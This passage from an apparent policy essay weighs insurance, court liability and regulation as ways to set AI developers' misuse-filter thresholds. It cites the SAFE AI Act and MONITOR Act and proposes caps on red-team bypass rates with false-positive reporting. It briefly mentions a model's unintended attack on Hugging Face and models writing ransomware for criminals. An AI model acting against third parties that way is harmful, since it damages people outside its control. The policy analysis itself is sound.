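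That works for losses that occur often enough for insurers to price. They have no record of AI-assisted pandemics, and no company could pay for one. US nuclear insurance has a similar limit. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners buy private insurance and share larger losses among themselves, but the law caps their total liability. Above the cap, the public or the victims may bear the loss, so insurance alone gives owners too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

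### Courts and regulators

Liability lets the people who are harmed recover their losses from the developer. It doesn't have to be exact to improve the threshold. If the developer in the example still bears half of the blocking costs but pays for all of the harm, it will set the threshold slightly too strictly and block 25% of harmless requests. The total cost is then $2.9 million, compared with a minimum of $2.8 million and with $15.2 million when the developer pays for only 1% of the harm.

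Courts have trouble getting close to that result. A victim may never learn that an attacker used a model, let alone prove that the attack would have failed without it. Cases take years, and a developer cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm bears at most 5% of the loss. Liability is also one-sided, because a user wrongly refused help will rarely have a claim.

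The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face appears to be such an action. It is less clear that the bill would cover a model that writes ransomware at a criminal's request, since the model did what its user intended. Such liability would therefore give developers more reason to contain their agents than to change how they set misuse filters.

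A regulator can take everyone's losses into account and hold all developers to the same limit, so that a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one. It can also act before anyone is hurt. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A regulator's main weakness is that it depends on what developers choose to report. The SAFE AI Act would address this by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Neither proposal was law as of 4 December 2026.

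Regulators are biased too, toward restriction, because the public blames them for the disasters they allow and rarely notices the benefits they block. The June export controls on Fable and Mythos show how much can be lost as a result. Like those controls, an approval requirement holds back a whole model when only a few of its abilities may be dangerous.

A threshold written into law would also soon be out of date, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, while Anthropic changed Fable's filters three times between August and November. Because neither bill would override stronger state laws, the strictest state could end up setting the margin for the whole country.

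Reactor licensing avoids some of these problems because the NRC sets the safety criteria and a default margin that owners can reduce with better meters. For misuse that could kill many people, a regulator could similarly cap the share of harmful requests that skilled testers get past a filter, and impose a broad default filter on any developer that cannot show it meets the cap. Developers would choose their own classifiers and thresholds, and could block fewer harmless requests by improving them.

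The regulator should also require an estimate of false positives from a random sample of blocked requests, reported separately for groups such as security teams and biologists. Without that figure, a developer could meet the cap by blocking nearly everything, and the people who lost access would have little evidence to challenge the decision. When the harm is smaller and recoverable, advance approval is harder to justify, and liability with insurance is probably enough.
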